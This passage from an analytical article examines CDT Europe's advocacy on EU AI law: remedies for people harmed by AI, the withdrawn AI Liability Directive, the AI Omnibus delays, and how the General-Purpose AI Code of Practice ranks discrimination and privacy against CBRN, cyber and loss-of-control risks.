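The comparison shows where claims could fail, but the article gives no figures on how often they do. Equality law is probably the rejected applicant's best route, since it gives her a claim against the employer itself. She would have difficulty finding enough evidence for an initial case, but an explanation under Article 86 or the provider's technical documentation could help. CDT Europe is right that there is a gap, but in her case it is more a lack of evidence than of legal rights. She would benefit most from access to evidence before she has to decide whether to sue.

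The proposed AI Liability Directive, a separate law on compensation for harm caused by AI, would have provided such access by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence to people still considering a claim. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", Euronews (2025) reported. CDT Europe called this a "significant setback", and Lazaro Cabrera said that AI's complexity and lack of transparency made harm notoriously difficult to prove, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*.

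In April, CDT Europe joined ARTICLE 19, ECNL, Enforce, Mozilla and the consumer organisation BEUC in asking the Commission to start work on new liability rules. In their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they wrote that product liability law does not cover discrimination or allow claims against deployers, such as a bank that bought its AI. They wanted liability without fault, so victims would not have to prove that a company had been careless. This went further than the withdrawn proposal, which kept fault as the basis for claims.

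According to Mondaq's *The Great Reversal in European AI Governance*, opponents thought existing EU law protected people well enough. People can still sue under national fault-based rules, but these differ between countries and usually require the victim to prove what went wrong inside the system.

In May 2025 CDT Europe also organised a panel on what market surveillance authorities could learn from data protection authorities about remedies (CPDP, *Effective Remedies for AI-Induced Harms*, 2025). Under the GDPR, data protection authorities must investigate complaints to an appropriate extent and tell complainants the outcome. Similar duties under the AI Act would fix part of the problem without a new liability law.

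### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act, postpones the main high-risk duties. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the new dates get transitional relief, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

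Industry wanted a delay because technical standards would not be ready in time, guidance was still missing and several countries had yet to set up their authorities, as DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, wanted fixed dates so that businesses could plan. The Commission had proposed linking the rules' start date to the availability of standards, with a final deadline, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

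CDT Europe wanted the high-risk safeguards to apply promptly. In their 2026 article, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier also called for stronger remedies, better protection of sensitive data and fewer loopholes. They opposed plans to exempt some internal business software and products under sectoral laws, and to let more companies use simplified compliance procedures.

Industry was right that companies need standards before they can build and test systems to meet them, but a FRIA does not depend on technical standards in the same way. A city can work out whom its welfare software might harm without waiting for a standard on accuracy or cybersecurity. Lawmakers could have delayed the technical requirements for providers while letting Article 27 apply on time.

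The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under the Article 6(3) filter. The EU's data protection bodies advised against this because it would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* pointed out that the change would save only about €100 per company by the Commission's own estimate.

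The final deal weakened the registration duty but did not fully remove it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had warned in March that the compromise texts would let providers leave out key information. Outsiders can still see that a provider has used the filter, but with less information they will find it harder to tell whether the provider was entitled to use it.

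## Fundamental rights in the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The vendor of the supermarket chain's ranking software may have built it on a general-purpose model from a provider such as OpenAI or Mistral. If the model is biased against some applicants, the software may be too. The Act regulates the vendor and the model provider separately, and the Code of Practice explains how the provider can show that it complies. From late 2024, CDT Europe tried to get discrimination, privacy and other rights onto the Code's list of risks that providers of the most capable models must assess.

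### How experts drafted the Code

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera was a member of the working groups. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. The Act's deadline was 2 May.

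The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must assess each risk that the Code singles out and define tiers of danger for it. For cyberattacks, a model in a low tier might help amateurs exploit known flaws, while one in a high tier might be able to break into a well-defended network on its own. The third draft also required providers to name an unacceptable tier for each of these risks. Risks left off the list, such as discrimination, did not need tiers, so a provider could release a model without deciding what level of discrimination was unacceptable.

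### Should evidence or severity come first?

The first draft put cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the top of its list and discrimination at the bottom. In its submission, CDT Europe called this order "backwards". It accepted that the list was not exhaustive and that the Code should weigh both the likelihood and severity of harms. But it expected providers to concentrate on the risks highlighted in the Code, and thought the draft favoured severe risks with little evidence over harms already happening. It wanted the drafters to start with the best-evidenced risks, or at least to state that the order did not indicate priority. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made a similar argument in *EU AI Act*, warning that better-evidenced risks would probably go under-resourced.

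The dispute is hard to settle because multiplying probability by severity gives very different answers when nobody knows the probability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Risk | Probability | Harm if it happens | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Weapons attack, low estimate | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Weapons attack, high estimate | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

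Bias ranks first under the low estimate, but the attack does under the high one. The order flips when the attack's probability is 0.09%, and the available evidence may not be precise enough to show whether the true probability is above or below that. If a provider thinks the two estimates are equally plausible, the average probability is about 0.5% and the attack scores 505, well above bias. Weak evidence therefore doesn't justify ranking a catastrophic risk last.

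CDT Europe's argument is stronger on how providers should spend their money. Spending on a vaguely defined risk such as "loss of control" may achieve little if nobody knows how to measure or reduce it, whereas providers can already test for bias. A small open-source project can't do everything, but the largest providers can afford to work on both.

The submission also said there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models added significantly to cyber and CBRN risks compared with existing technologies, citing a research survey and a US government report, both from 2024. That may have been a fair summary of the published evidence then, but it is out of date for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted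 hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

More attacks of a familiar kind still add risk. By CDT Europe's own rule of ranking risks by evidence, cyberattacks now belong near the top of the list, where the drafters put them two years earlier. The British statement does not settle anything about biological weapons, and neither would a lack of attacks, because such attacks are rare. Providers can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with such weapons, and a ranking by evidence should count the results.

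### What else CDT Europe wanted in the Code

The first draft of the code listed only "large-scale illegal discrimination". CDT Europe wanted to drop "large-scale" because providers might neglect small minorities, and "illegal" because it was unclear how discrimination law applies to models. EU law also leaves out some grounds of discrimination, such as socio-economic status. The submission proposed covering bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person. This proposal fits the Act's definition of systemic risks as ones that can spread at scale well enough, since a widely used model can harm a small minority in every country where people use it.

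CDT Europe also wanted the list to include privacy, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), such as fake nude pictures of real people. Models can memorise and reproduce personal data, and larger models memorise more. Some image models had been trained on datasets containing CSAM and could generate more of it. The most effective detection tools compare images with known material, so they miss newly generated images.

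CDT Europe warned in its submission that efforts to reduce risks could restrict free expression. Vaccine research can look like weapons research, and every political campaign tries to persuade people. CDT Europe admitted that its own additions had the same problem, since a crude filter against sexual imagery could block sex education. It preferred safeguards based on users' behaviour to ones that analyse what they write.

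Under the first draft, only the AI Office would have received a model's test results, its design specifications and the provider's methods for finding bias in the training data. CDT Europe wanted downstream firms, such as the maker of the ranking software, to get all of this, along with the reasons for choosing particular tests and the tests' known limits. Providers have good reason to hide training methods from customers who may also be competitors. Test results reveal much less, and the software maker needs them to choose a model that treats applicants fairly.

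CDT Europe objected that the draft seemed to require every provider, including those releasing open-source models, to have an acceptable use policy restricting what people may do with a model. The Act only requires a provider to disclose such a policy if it has one, and most open-source licences don't restrict uses. Some newer licences do, which lets a provider ask hosting platforms to remove models that break the terms. CDT Europe did not say which kind of licence was better, but it did not want the Code's drafters to decide the question by accident.

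### The dispute over the third draft

The third draft, from March 2025, made four risks compulsory: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to an optional list that also included privacy, freedom of expression, CSAM and NCII.

The drafters argued that systemic risks had to arise from "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They thought other rules would deal better with the optional risks, naming the Act's chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters also held the companies that use the models responsible for applications that infringe rights, because model developers do not know all the ways other companies will use their models.

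CDT Europe replied on 18 March with a paper, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). In it, CDT Europe argued that a model's reach matters as much as its capabilities. A moderately biased model can do great harm if thousands of companies build on it. CDT Europe also pointed out that the Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the third draft, providers might have had to report harm that they had not been required to look for.

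The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which supports the drafters. But the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110, which explains it, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The drafters could reasonably ask whether a particular case of bias came from advanced capabilities, but they had much less basis for making the whole category optional.

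CDT Europe also argued that rights risks can arise from advanced capabilities. It cited research on dialect prejudice, which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English even though they understand it better. This is a good counterexample to the idea that bias will disappear as models improve. It does not prove that bias is specific to the most advanced models, since smaller ones are biased too. The drafters' test would be hard to apply to a harm that already exists and can get worse as models grow.

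CDT Europe then went through the laws that the drafters had named.

Most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to systems, not models, and many systems built on a powerful model are not high-risk. If a landlord asks an ordinary chatbot which applicants to invite to a viewing, the high-risk rules do not require anyone to check it for bias, because Annex III does not list private renting. CDT Europe is right about this gap, but its argument is weaker for high-risk systems. The paper says that a system's provider only has to reduce risks it can address through the system's design or by supplying technical information, so it would not have to address bias that comes from the model. Yet the provider of a system that ranks people could test the results, hide names from the model or switch to another model. To do this well, it needs information from the model's provider, and the third draft of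 the code did not require model providers to tell downstream firms how they had looked for bias.

The GDPR covers many uses of personal data in training, but regulators decide case by case whether a finished model still contains personal data. CDT Europe wanted the Code to turn the regulators' suggested safeguards into standard practice. That would have been useful, but this reply is the least convincing of the four because regulators can already use the GDPR against model providers. By then, several European data protection authorities had opened investigations into the Chinese company DeepSeek's app and its R1 model.

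The DSA requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that just develops a model does not have to do one. CDT Europe added that platforms' first reports had focused on what users do and neglected the platforms' own algorithms. The DMA regulates the largest digital companies as "gatekeepers", but it leaves out some model providers and contains no duty to assess risks to rights.

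Later in March the office joined 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others in a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, *Civil society’s urgent warning*. The letter responded to another argument for the draft, that the Code should resemble the safety frameworks many companies already used so that they could comply easily. According to the letter, only one of those frameworks included a serious attempt to address human rights and CSAM. The signatories feared that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign it.

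*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) addressed the same dispute. Lazaro Cabrera wrote it with Laura Caroli, who had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, and the academic David Evan Harris. The article used DeepSeek's R1 as an example. DeepSeek reported training R1 with too little computation for the Act to presume systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it as posing such a risk because it had many users. Even then, signing the Code would not have required DeepSeek to address the harmful bias that testers had found in R1. The article also noted that Bengio had edited the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers bias and privacy among the risks of general-purpose AI. But that report surveys all kinds of risks, while the Code's drafters had to decide which ones a company must act on.

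### The final Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the same four risks as "specified" systemic risks, which every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. It replaced the optional list with a requirement that providers also list other risks that could come from their model and could be systemic, drawing on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples that providers must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

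The provider then analyses each risk on its list and decides which ones are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The drafters therefore kept the reading of the Act that CDT Europe had opposed. A provider could list discrimination, observe that older and weaker models also discriminate, and conclude that it is not a systemic risk. But the provider has to describe this process in a report to the AI Office, which can then question the decision. Under the third draft, a provider could more easily have ignored discrimination.

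If a rights risk does pass the test, the provider must define tiers for it, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and may not release the model unless it judges the risk acceptable. The final text no longer requires a tier labelled "unacceptable". Providers must instead define at least one tier that the model has not reached and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so they still set their own limits.

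CDT Europe published a reaction on 11 July, according to ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance*. The final Code partly meets CDT Europe's earlier demands. It includes all the subjects CDT Europe wanted to add, but none is among the four risks that providers always have to assess.

On free expression, the Code encourages precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical capabilities. CDT Europe's submission raised a similar concern about vaccines. The Code also defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. This should exclude ordinary persuasion, although a provider may struggle to tell a dishonest campaign from a merely aggressive one.

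The Code also gives open-source providers some of what CDT Europe had asked for. Other providers must ban copyright infringement in their acceptable use policies, but open-source providers only have to point out the prohibition in the model's documentation. Gilbert + Tobin notes that this leaves the open-source licence intact. The Code's other copyright duties, such as obeying websites' instructions to web crawlers, still apply to open-source providers. CDT Europe had also asked how far developers must protect a model that they plan to publish. The Code requires security until publication but exempts any model less capable than one already available for download.

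The last round of changes angered some of the MEPs who had worked on the Act. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and others complained that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks. They said Parliament had no say on these changes, while most providers had reportedly seen the full text. Benifei nonetheless said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The industry group CCIA Europe was also unhappy, calling the Code overly prescriptive and saying it went beyond the Act.

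### Signatures, enforcement and the imagery ban

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral soon said they would sign. Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The general purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in other ways that they comply. Meta must therefore still assess systemic risks, though it has more room to argue about what they are.

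The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026, and can enforce them for models already on the market from August 2027. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 concerned safety incidents, so they give little indication of what the AI Office would do if a provider decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

The AI Omnibus has since gone further than the Code on sexual imagery. Article 5, as reproduced in *Prohibited AI Practices*, now bans companies from marketing an AI system whose purpose is to generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without major technical changes, unless they have adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its provider reliably prevents this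 use and corrects misuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

In 2024, CDT Europe had instead asked for a duty on providers of the largest models to assess this risk. The ban covers systems of any size, including a "nudification" app built on a small model that the Code's safety chapter would not cover. But the ban applies to finished systems, so the Code still matters for a powerful model that other companies have not yet built into a product.
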